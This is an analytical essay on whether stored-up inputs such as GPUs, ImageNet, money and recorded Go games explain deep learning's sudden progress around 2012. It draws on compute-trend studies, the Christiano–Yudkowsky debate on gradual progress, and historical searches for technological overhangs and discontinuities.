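Go offers a clearer example of an overhang, without neural networks. Faster processors let chess programs search deeper, but they didn't do the same for Go programs, because Go has far more possible moves and it is hard to tell who is ahead. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. If processing power doubled every two years, as the site assumes, about an eightfold increase went largely unused.

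Monte Carlo tree search, a new method that reached Go in 2006, let Go programs make use of the available computing power. The program plays many random games from the current position and spends more of them on the moves that win most often, so with more processors it can play more games. This is close to Sandberg's scenario, in which the hardware exists before the software that can use it.

Chess is a useful comparison because its programs could use the same processors all along. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018, and only one notable smaller jump, of four years' progress, in 2008. This is what one would expect if no stock of unused inputs had built up. The size of the jump in Go after 2006 is less clear, because the rating data for early programs are poor and the improvement was spread over several years.

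### How AlphaGo worked

Go programmers started to consider deep convolutional networks late in 2014. DeepMind, which Google had bought that year, combined two kinds of these networks with tree search in AlphaGo. It used a policy network to select promising moves and a value network to estimate who would win from a given position. DeepMind trained AlphaGo first on human games and then on games AlphaGo played against itself.

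AlphaGo's networks make the search much smaller. With about 250 legal moves per turn, there are almost 4 billion ways to play the next four moves. If the policy network picks ten good candidates each turn, there are only 10,000. The value network then judges the resulting positions, so the program depends less on playing random games to the end. Without any search, the networks played at about the level of the best earlier programs.

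In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in all five formal games, though he won two of five faster informal ones. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs took more than thirty years to go from human beginner to superhuman level.

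AlphaGo's first training data came from KGS, a website where people play Go for fun. These games were a stock in the full sense because they had accumulated for reasons unrelated to AI. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, showed that they were not necessary. It learned only from games against itself, using a great deal of computing power, and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

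### Better methods or more hardware?

AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs against Fan Hui. Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, and only one, from Facebook, that definitely used GPUs. Comparing AlphaGo with these programs therefore doesn't separate the effect of its method from the effect of its much greater hardware.

DeepMind tested AlphaGo on different hardware and measured its strength on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. The weakest set-up, with 48 CPUs and a single GPU, was rated about 2200, roughly the level of a strong amateur. The strongest was rated well over 3000, which is professional level. The weakest set-up was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, the leading commercial programs, and perhaps no better than the newest version of Zen.

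Most of AlphaGo's lead over its rivals depended on extra hardware, but hardware alone might not have been enough. Crazy Stone used no GPUs, and nobody had tested whether it would gain 800 points from a much larger cluster. The networks gave DeepMind a way to turn GPUs into playing strength, so the contributions of the networks and the hardware can't simply be added up. AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's program had one or two.

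### AlphaGo and the earlier trend

ARK Invest's *alphago beating lee sedol* equates AlphaGo's improvement in a single year with ten years of progress by older methods. This estimate ignores AlphaGo's extra hardware and the progress of other programs that had begun using neural networks. Facebook's program had gained two to three amateur grades within a few months, and an experimental version of Zen had also improved, reportedly because of neural networks.

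Before AlphaGo, forecasts of when programs would beat the top Go players varied widely. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, thought it would take about another decade. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the existing trend and predicted it in four years, or about 2015. If superhuman play came in 2017, as Grace suggests, Yamashita's forecast was two years too early and AlphaGo was not ahead of the 2011 trend.

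Progress had slowed after 2011, however, so a forecast from 2014 would have given a later date. Brundage suggests that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule, and less far ahead after accounting for hardware and effort. That estimate seems more plausible than a decade. The slowdown and the later burst look a little like a stall and a release, but the burst came with a new method, a much larger team and Google's money.

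### Why these fields came later

| Field | First strong result with deep networks | Ahead of other methods | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 2009 | 2012 | 3 |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2012 | 0 |
| Translation | 2014 | 2016 | 2 |
| Atari games | 2013 | 2013 | 0 |
| Go | late 2014 | 2015 | 1 |

Translation and games came later than speech because their first strong results came later. The dates are rough, but after those results, neither took longer than speech had.

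The missing idea in translation was a practical way to turn one sequence into another of a different length and order. The idea was not wholly new, as Bahdanau and colleagues cite a neural translation method that Forcada and Ñeco published in 1997, the same year as the LSTM. A lack of computing power probably explains most of the delay after that. Sutskever's network would have taken about 37 days to train on one GPU, or between one and seven years on a CPU if GPUs were 10 to 70 times as fast.

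By 2012 a company with eight GPUs could probably have trained such a network in a month or so, so slow chips don't explain the last two years or so of the delay. During those years, researchers still had to work out how to train the networks on long sentences, and few people had the skills to try. Attention and word pieces then made the networks good enough to replace phrase-based systems.

For Atari games, researchers still had to combine old learning rules with a deep network that could process images. For Go, they had to combine such networks with a tree search method first applied to the game only in 2006. Speech recognition had no comparable obstacle, because a network only had to replace the Gaussian mixtures.

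## The growth in training compute, 2012 to 2018

Google's translation system and AlphaGo both used far more chips than AlexNet. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the training compute of the largest known runs rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given only a 7-fold increase.

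The remaining factor of more than 40,000 could have come from chips that already existed, new kinds of chip, new spending, or new ways of training on many chips at once. Only the existing chips would be an overhang as most writers use the word.

### Counting AlexNet's operations

OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute in two ways. The first was to count the operations. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiplications to process one image, each followed by an addition, which doubles the count. The backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward pass, since it computes one gradient for each weight and another to send back to the layer below. Including it triples the count. With 90 passes through 1.2 million images, the total is:

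1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 0.0056 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI gives 0.0054, probably because it started from a less rounded count.

The second method uses only the hardware and the training time. AlexNet's two graphics cards were each rated at 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.00158 petaflop/s, and ran for about 5.5 days. Chips rarely reach their rated speed, so OpenAI assumed that they achieved a third of it:

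2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

The close match is reassuring, because many papers give enough detail for only one of the two methods. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of 2 or 3 of the true values, which is accurate enough to measure growth of this size.

### Four periods of hardware use

OpenAI divides the history into four periods.

| Period | Hardware in large training runs | Petaflop/s-days | Limit on larger runs |
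|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | Mostly CPUs | | Few researchers used GPUs |
| 2012 to 2014 | 1 to 8 GPUs | 0.001 to 0.1 | Few groups had the means to train on many GPUs |
| 2014 to 2016 | 10 to 100 GPUs | 0.1 to 10 | Each additional GPU helped less |
| 2016 to 2017 | Hundreds of GPUs or more, and TPUs | Above 10 | New training methods raised the limit |

OpenAI attributed the growth in training compute partly to better chips, but mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Its estimates for individual systems support this explanation.

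| Training run | Chips | Rated speed per chip (10^12 FLOP/s) | Days | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 0.0058 |
| Sutskever's translation network, 2014 | 8 | 3.5 | 10 | 0.093 |
| Deep Speech 2, for speech recognition, 2015 | 16 | 6.0 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Xception, for image recognition, 2016 | 60 | 8.5 | 30 | 5.0 |
| Neural Architecture Search, 2016 | 800 | 4.2 | 28 | 31 |

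Neural Architecture Search, a Google project in which a program searched for good network designs, used 400 times as many chips as AlexNet. Each chip was 2.7 times as fast and ran for 5.1 times as long, so the total training compute was about 5,400 times AlexNet's. If every doubling counts equally, more chips account for 70 percent of this growth, longer runs for 19 percent and faster chips for 11 percent.

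The balance among these factors later changed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, made a similar breakdown of the growth in training compute for the largest models from 2018 onward. Each year, these models used chips that were 1.41 times as fast as the year before, used 1.69 times as many of them, and trained for 1.53 times as long. The increase in the number of chips accounts for only about 40 percent of that growth.

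The split between chip time and work per chip-day is less certain for AlphaGo Zero. Carey (2018) puts its training compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, and reports that the run would have cost $35 million at $6.50 an hour, Google's public price for its TPU chips. That implies about 5.4 million chip-hours, or 224,000 chip-days, compared with 11 chip-days for AlexNet. Chip time therefore rose about 20,000-fold, and work per chip-day about 16-fold. If the run lasted four to six weeks, it used 5,000 to 8,000 chips at once.

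### What counts as one training run

Neither of the two largest runs trained a single network on a fixed set of examples. Neural Architecture Search trained 12,800 small networks, and OpenAI calculated that each took about a third as much compute as AlexNet. Google could use 800 GPUs because these networks could be trained in parallel.

AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to generate training data by playing games against itself. Counting those games is reasonable, since AlphaGo Zero could not have learned without them, but AlexNet's figure does not count the work of producing ImageNet's photographs. A table by Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/250 of OpenAI's figure, most likely because Epoch's figure leaves out the games. By that measure, AlphaGo Zero used only about 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet.

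In the same table, the largest training run through 2017 is Google's 2016 translation system, at 14,000 times AlexNet's compute. This figure also depends on a guess, because OpenAI multiplied its estimate for the published network by about 32 to reflect that the version Google's customers used was trained on far more text. Training compute clearly grew very fast, but the factor of 300,000 depends heavily on how one counts a single unusual system.

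### Existing compute and usable compute

Enough chips for much larger runs existed in 2012. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, led the world ranking that November with a measured speed of 17.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At that speed, AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 training operations would take 27 seconds. The ranking measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, but AlexNet needed only 32-bit, so Titan should have been even faster.

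In practice, Titan could not have come close to training AlexNet in 27 seconds, because the training steps had to run in sequence. AlexNet's program adjusted the weights after every batch of 128 images, and each batch used the weights produced by the previous one. Ninety passes through the images make about 840,000 batches, so a 27-second run would allow 32 microseconds for each. In that time, the machines would have had to combine their gradients for 61 million weights, about 240 megabytes of data. No computer network of the time was nearly that fast. Even with only one image per GPU, each batch would have used just 128 of Titan's more than 18,000 GPUs.

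The obvious way to use more chips is to train with larger batches. Each chip processes some of the images in a batch, and the program averages the gradients from all the chips before changing the weights. But averaging over 100 times as many images makes the gradient only about 10 times less noisy, so beyond some batch size additional chips hardly speed up learning. OpenAI says this limited training runs from 2014 to 2016. Over the next two years, researchers learned to train with much larger batches, and faster connections between chips made it easier to combine the results. Architecture search and self-play largely avoided the problem, since thousands of chips can train separate networks or play separate games.

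Google had the same difficulty with the network it trained on 16,000 CPU cores in 2012. Epoch AI lists what appears to be this network at 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP, only 1.3 times AlexNet's total. AlexNet's two gaming cards could have done that much arithmetic in about a week, while Google's cores took three days. If the estimate is right, each core averaged about 1.5 × 10^8 FLOP/s, perhaps 1 or 2 percent of its theoretical speed. The group that trained a network of the same size in 2013 used 12 GPUs across three machines, not the four GPUs that Hooker reports. Its training was probably more efficient partly because a dozen fast chips exchange less data than a thousand machines.

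By the second test, most of the computing power of 2012 was raw material and not yet an overhang. A competent research group could not have trained AlexNet on Titan in a minute, or even an hour, because the necessary methods took several more years to develop.

### Five dollars and three million dollars

AlexNet was so cheap to train that spending could grow enormously before it became a burden. If its two graphics cards cost $500 each and lasted three years, 5.5 days of training used up about $5 worth of hardware. This leaves out electricity and trial runs, but training would still have been cheap with them included. Carey estimates that AlphaGo Zero's final run cost Google around $3 million, and that computing for the whole project cost $3 million to $10 million.

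Cheaper computing explains little of the growth. According to Carey, the cost of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of 3 to 19 in the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. For training compute to rise 300,000-fold, spending on the largest run must have risen between 16,000-fold and 110,000-fold.

Higher spending also explains most of the growth in training compute for more ordinary systems. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that the cost of a final training run rose about 3.2-fold a year between 2009 and 2022. Training compute grew roughly 4.4-fold a year over a similar period, so spending accounts for about four-fifths of the growth, again counting every doubling equally.

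The largest idle input in 2012 was therefore arguably money. Google could have afforded a $3 million training run then, and its income came from advertising, so money passes the first test. But companies had no good reason to spend it on training until AlexNet and the speech results showed that neural networks worked, and they had little ability to spend it well until the new methods of parallel training arrived. Some of the money then went to TPUs, which did not exist in 2012.

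### A faster trend without a jump

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) looked at 123 notable systems released since 1952 and found that training compute began to grow faster between 2010 and 2012, with no noticeable jump. Their results change little whether the faster trend starts in 2010 or 2012. If the revival had suddenly released a large stock of compute, the amount used per model should have jumped around 2012.

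| Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, without the largest systems | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Largest systems, September 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 |
| September 2012 to December 2017, all systems | 3.7 | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| September 2012 to December 2017, without the largest systems | 4.5 | 3.2 to 7.8 |

For the period that OpenAI studied, Sevilla and colleagues find a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. They think OpenAI mixed two trends. By their account, ordinary systems kept doubling in compute about every six months, while a separate group of very large systems appeared in late 2015 with AlphaGo and started at 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. Large companies paid for the second group. The team first chose the large systems by eye, then set a cut-off that matched the choice, and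 says it is not confident that the two groups are really separate.

AlexNet's accuracy jumped several years ahead of the trend in image recognition, but its training compute was roughly on trend. The largest system of 2010 in Epoch AI's table, a language model from Johns Hopkins University, used 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP. AlexNet used nearly nine times as much two years later, a doubling about every eight months.

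OpenAI later extended its analysis back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, in line with Moore's law, and that AI winters and booms had only a small effect. This is a serious difficulty for the strong claim, because if compute had piled up unused during the neural-network winter, the amount researchers used should have grown more slowly than chips improved, but it kept pace. Researchers seem to have spent about the same on each project throughout and received more computation for their money.

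The evidence is limited, however. The extension added only about ten older systems, and OpenAI considers its compute estimates for them accurate only to within a factor of ten. The extension includes only well-known results, so it cannot show how many other projects researchers abandoned or never started.

### Epoch AI's compute overhang

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, published in 2024, tentatively suggests a compute overhang between 2010 and 2018, meaning that experiments were small compared with the computing power available. In this account, developers discovered that larger networks worked better and moved to larger groups of GPUs. Training runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed.

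The slowdown appears among models that ranked in the top ten for training compute when they were released. Excluding AlphaGo Zero and a closely related program, the best fit shows growth slowing to 4.2-fold a year after 2018, though the date could be anywhere from late 2016 to mid-2019. The average from 2010 to mid-2020 was 6.9-fold a year. Epoch AI is not certain of its explanation for the slowdown, whose estimated size and date depend on how Epoch AI fits the trend.

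A training run of 10^22 FLOP uses 21,000 times as much compute as AlexNet did. If ordinary progress in chips supplied a factor of 7, the stock accounted for the remaining factor of about 3,000. That is far more than the 10- to 70-fold speed-up from moving to GPUs, which AlexNet had already used.

This is probably the best case for an overhang in the history, but it differs from the strong claim in two ways. The stock took six to eight years to use up, because people had to learn how to use it and persuade companies to pay. And if OpenAI's older figures are right, the gap between what researchers used and what rich organisations could afford had probably existed for decades, so the winter did not create it.

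### Lower returns and rising costs

OpenAI presented its trend as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, argued that the data could equally support the opposite view. People had already seen how much AI had improved, so if compute had grown faster than they thought, each increase in compute had produced less progress than they thought. He also argued that such rapid growth was harder to sustain, so progress would probably slow soon. In other fields, such as drug development, he pointed out, people usually treat rapidly rising research spending as a bad sign.

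*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 reply, accepted that this should lower estimates of how good the algorithms were. But it argued that nobody could measure AI's capabilities precisely, so those capabilities may also have been higher than people believed. It predicted that computing power would pass the level of the human brain within a few years, creating a "hardware overhang" until someone found the right algorithms, much as Shulman and Sandberg had imagined in 2010.

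Garfinkel's first point is arithmetically sound. Progress after 2012 was fast partly because of a one-off rise in spending from a very low level, so its speed is weaker evidence of how well neural networks would do once spending grew more slowly.

Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years before training runs became too expensive. If training compute grew tenfold a year while computation became cheaper at the rates above, the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from $10 million, it would reach $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. It would reach $200 billion, or 1 percent of the US economy, in 5 to 6 years. Specialised chips that made computation another 1,000 times cheaper would add only 3 or 4 years.

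Growth in training compute slowed sharply after 2018. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million to train. A run large enough to stay on the earlier trend would have needed about 100 times as much compute and cost $200 million to $1.5 billion.

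The size of this slowdown again depends on the estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. By OpenAI's estimate, GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. By Epoch AI's lower estimate, the largest run up to May 2018 was an image-recognition network trained with 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP, and GPT-3 used 36 times as much two years later. On that estimate, compute still doubled about every five months, more slowly than in OpenAI's trend.

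Training compute has continued to grow rapidly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about a billion times as much as AlexNet. By the third test, any compute that was idle in 2012 cannot explain growth that has lasted this long, which companies have sustained by buying new chips.

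### Compute and algorithms in image recognition

The largest training runs contributed little to the fall in ImageNet errors. ResNet, the 2015 winner, took about 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train, only about 20 times as much as AlexNet. The 2014 contest shows how much network design mattered. One GoogLeNet network took about three times as much compute as AlexNet. Oxford's 19-layer network took about seven times as much as GoogLeNet, but Oxford came second. Both teams combined several networks, so the comparison is rough.

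In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured algorithmic progress by the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, this took 44 times less compute than in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. They measured savings only at this level of accuracy, and new methods may save more or less at higher levels.

In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used a statistical model of many ImageNet results to separate the effects of compute, data and algorithms. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every nine months, with a wide range of 4 to 25 months, and that algorithms contributed roughly as much to progress as additional compute did. Epoch AI credits larger scale with about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024.

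These shares cannot be exact, because compute and algorithms depend on each other. Researchers with more compute can test more designs, and some designs, such as ResNet's, are useful mainly in networks that need a lot of compute. But if algorithms contributed about half of the progress in image recognition, much of that half came from ideas that nobody had in 2012, so those ideas could not have been among the inputs built up during the AI winter.

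## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below compares the four inputs, the money that paid for the growth in training compute, and four of the fields that switched to neural networks. "Years to dominance" is the time from a field's first strong result with a deep network to when such networks led the field.

| Input or field | Who built it up, and why | Years usable but unused | What unlocked it | Size of the jump | Years to dominance |
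|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation and convolutional networks | Researchers in control theory, vision and AI, for their own work | None on cheques, 2 or 3 on photographs | Graphics chips and ImageNet | – | – |
| Graphics chips | Nvidia and its rivals, for gamers | 2 in a few groups, 5 in most of computer vision | CUDA | Training 10 to 70 times faster | – |
| Labelled photographs | Fei-Fei Li's team, for computer vision | 2 or 3 | A deep network on graphics chips | – | – |
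| Skill with neural networks | A few groups, partly to study the brain | None, but few people had it | Strong results from 2009 on | – | – |
| Money for training | Companies such as Google, from advertising | Unclear | Proof that the networks worked, and ways to use many chips | About 3,000 times more training compute, over 6 to 8 years | – |
| Image recognition | The inputs above | 2 or 3 | AlexNet | 36% fewer errors, or 3 to 6 years of progress | 1 |
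| Speech recognition | Companies and public projects, for older recognisers | About 2 | Deep networks on graphics chips | 7 to 32% fewer errors | 3 |
| Translation | Public bodies, for their own readers | About 2 | Sequence-to-sequence learning, then attention | 58 to 87% of the gap to human translators | 2 |
| Go | Players, for fun | About 2 | Deep networks combined with tree search | Perhaps a few years of progress | 1 |

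Graphics chips, company money, translated documents and recorded Go games pass the first test, because they grew for reasons outside AI. Labelled photographs fail it, while recorded speech, skill with neural networks and the old ideas pass it only in part.

The waits were short by the second test. Neural networks were out of favour for more than fifteen years, but no input with a clear date was usable and left unused for more than about five of those years. Money is the hardest case to judge, because companies had it before anyone knew how to spend so much on one network. The longest clear wait was in computer Go before programs used neural networks, where about six years of faster processors brought little improvement until tree search arrived.

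The third test gives mixed results. The move to GPUs was a one-time gain, as one would expect from the release of a built-up stock, and speech networks drew on old recordings for several years. But later progress also depended on new network designs and new chips, and AlphaGo Zero trained without human games.

### Inputs that grew by themselves and inputs that people had to make

If everyone working on neural networks had stopped in 1998, graphics chips would have been just as fast in 2012, the web would have held the same photographs, and the United Nations would have translated the same documents. Li might still have built ImageNet, since her team gave neural networks almost no thought. But few people would have known how to train a deep network, and rectified linear units and dropout would probably not have been ready.

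A long wait therefore increased some inputs but not others. Labelled photographs depended on one team's decision to collect them, and skill depended on a few groups that kept recruiting students. In translation, a longer wait would have produced more text and faster chips but not the missing method.

### Stored inputs, a late input, or neglect

If stored inputs explain the jump of 2012, a longer stall should lead to a bigger jump. Neural networks stalled twice, from Minsky and Papert's critique of 1969 to the backpropagation paper of 1986, and from the mid-1990s to 2012. Each stall lasted roughly seventeen years, and computers improved greatly during both. Yet a decade after the first stall ended, neural networks had only a small lead over other methods at reading digits. The comparison is loose because no yearly record of error rates exists from the 1980s, but it provides no evidence that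 the length of a stall determines the size of the jump after it.

A second explanation, that one missing input arrived last, fits the dates better. Speech recognition lacked fast chips, translation lacked a method, and Go lacked deep networks that could work with tree search. This explanation allows for some overhang, but only from the inputs that grew while the last one was missing. But some part of every invention arrives last, so one can always explain it this way afterwards. The explanation also fits image recognition poorly, because no team entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, when chips, images and most of the methods were available.

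Neglect could explain those two years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued in debates with Eliezer Yudkowsky that progress is mostly gradual in fields with a lot of spending and obvious value. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so when many people are trying, somebody builds that version first. A new technology also tends to start out worse than the one it later replaces. In a small field, nobody may notice it until it takes the lead, whereas in a large one people see it improving and invest heavily before then.

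Neglect alone can produce a jump. In a made-up contest, for example, the old method scores 70 and gains 1 point a year. The new method would score 50 at first and gain 8 points a year from faster chips.

| Year | Old method | New method, if anyone tried it | Record if people try both every year | Record if nobody tries the new method until year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 71 | 58 | 71 | 71 |
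| 2 | 72 | 66 | 72 | 72 |
| 3 | 73 | 74 | 74 | 73 |
| 4 | 74 | 82 | 82 | 74 |
| 5 | 75 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

In both versions the record is 90 in year 5. With neglect, it rises by 16 points in a single year, which would have taken sixteen years at the old rate. Without neglect, it starts to rise faster in year 3, and anyone who follows the new method can see the change coming as early as year 1. The example exaggerates how much neglect enlarges the jump, because a real method depends on practice as well as faster chips and would be worse in year 5 if nobody had worked on it.

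Translation looks like a case without neglect, because neural networks took about two years to go from slightly behind the best older systems to clearly ahead. Speech recognition followed a similar pattern from 2009 to 2012, after companies with money and recordings took an interest. Image recognition looks more like a case of neglect, since the first deep network in the ImageNet contest was already far ahead, although people who followed work on traffic signs or small photographs had seen early evidence of this in 2011.

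Whether a field was neglected depends on how broadly it is defined. In a discussion with Christiano, one critic pointed out that few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. Similarly, computer vision was a busy field in 2012, but few of its researchers worked on deep networks for photographs. Someone who believes in smooth progress could explain away any jump by choosing, afterwards, a definition narrow enough to make the field look neglected. Christiano accepts that a little-known technology sometimes overtakes the leading one at a task people care about, but he thinks this accounts for a small share of progress.

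Yudkowsky objects that a nearly complete set of ideas need not produce nearly complete results. He argues that AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in Go. Christiano replies that very little had been invested in Go before AlphaGo. AlphaGo's much larger team and hardware support his reply, because earlier programs had lacked that kind of investment.

Researchers neglected neural networks partly because the networks did badly on larger images, which was partly because chips were slow and labelled images scarce. Missing inputs therefore probably explain most of the neural-network winter. Neglect explains the winter's last two or three years in computer vision and much of the suddenness of AlexNet's win. Inputs built up during the winter explain the one-time gain from GPUs and part of the later growth in training compute.

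### Heninger's search for other examples

If stalls generally store up progress, other technologies should show the same pattern. Jeffrey Heninger looked for it in several hundred graphs for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) and found no good example. Most of the graphs came from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries usually show a technology's cost and output over time. The rest came from 21 case studies of possible sudden progress.

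Heninger looked for a clear trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. When he found a similar pattern, he counted it as overhang only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

The nearest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. During the Second World War, industry turned to more urgent work, including developing jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record rose rapidly over the next two years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that the record's growth rate increased from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year.

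Even so, the record did not quite return to the trend of the 1920s and 1930s, and another pause followed. Few people were trying to break the record, and even the most expensive cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. Heninger suggests that someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more. Like image recognition, this case therefore combines a stored input with neglect.

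Progress in optical fibre, measured as data carried per second multiplied by distance, came closest to the expected pattern. It paused and then caught up with the old trend, but the cause was the technology itself. Most new generations of fibre systems needed one major change, while the fourth needed three at once, so it took longer and brought a larger gain. Of all Heninger's cases, this seems most like deep learning, which also needed several things together. Particle accelerators went through similar cycles, in which progress slowed as each design neared its limits and sped up after a new one.

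Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, seemed a promising test because industry in general kept improving and other countries kept making alcohol. Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that prices fell suddenly, but this is weak evidence because drinking also depends on habits and incomes.

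### What readers objected to

Several readers thought Heninger had dismissed good examples. One proposed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the building of warships between the world wars while aircraft kept improving. This reader calculated that the US carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, from 7.3 to 61.2, counting each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one.

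Heninger then looked at the total tonnage of the great powers' navies, which seemed to show overhang only for the United States and perhaps Italy. The data were also unreliable, in places by a factor of ten, and tonnage mostly depends on how much a country chooses to spend. Another reader noted that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan. The improved aircraft may be a real case of a stored input, but the fleet grew mainly because of wartime spending.

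Another reader argued that every technology is in overhang from the time its first ingredient exists until somebody builds it. In this sense, there is an overhang of aluminium for flying cars. That is true, but a concept that applies to every technology is useless for predicting a jump. The argument is a more general version of the weak claim about 2012.

A more serious objection is that imposed pauses are very rare, so a search can fail to find catch-up growth even if it usually follows them. Of the several hundred graphs, only those with an imposed pause test the idea. Heninger mentions many pauses followed by similar or slower growth but doesn't count how many were imposed. His search is good evidence that catch-up growth is uncommon in the history of technology, but much weaker evidence about how often it follows a ban.

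### Why the neural-network winter says little about bans

Heninger distinguishes pauses that a war or a law imposes on a technology from pauses caused by technical difficulties. The neural-network winter was mainly the second kind, since no government stopped anyone from training a network.

Recovery after a ban could be slower or faster than recovery after the winter. During the winter, Hinton, LeCun and others kept improving their methods and teaching students, so people with the right skills were ready when the chips and images became available. An effective ban would have stopped much of that work, which could have slowed the recovery. But a ban can also interrupt an approach that already works. Companies would then be waiting to resume, with money and plans, whereas in 2011 hardly anyone was waiting for deep networks.

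Heninger also gives reasons a ban might not lead to catch-up growth. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and a conference the next year replaced it with strict guidelines. Investors and students may also move to other fields during a ban, and a ban can reduce demand for the inputs.

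His last example is nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules raised its cost. Supporters hope that looser rules would make plants about ten times cheaper to build. Nobody expects plants to become a million times cheaper, which is where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now. One reader replied that better reactor designs have gone unused, so some catch-up is likely once the industry rebuilds its workforce and factories, though the cost of materials sets a limit.

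### How rare large jumps are

A related study by AI Impacts looked for sudden progress of any kind, with or without a pause before it. It measured each jump by how many years it put the technology ahead of the previous trend. For example, if a technology had been gaining 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer jumps large.

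The researchers examined 38 trends and found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them. Many of the earlier trends were too unclear for the jumps to mean much. Only ten events produced a large jump from a clear trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
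- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures

About a third of the trends had a jump of this kind, but the researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to have one. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which used a rougher count, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that about 4 of the 12 would meet the stricter standard. That would be 8 percent of the 50, which may still be too high. AlexNet was three to six years ahead of a very short trend, so it does not reach the ten-year threshold.

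The transatlantic flight is a useful comparison because aeroplanes had been improving since 1903 without a pause. Their speed could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When two British airmen managed this in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace estimates that an aeroplane as fast as the Wright brothers' first one would have been only about six years ahead of ships if it had had the range in 1903. Range was the missing input, and once aeroplanes had it, sixteen years of gains in speed showed up in the record at once.

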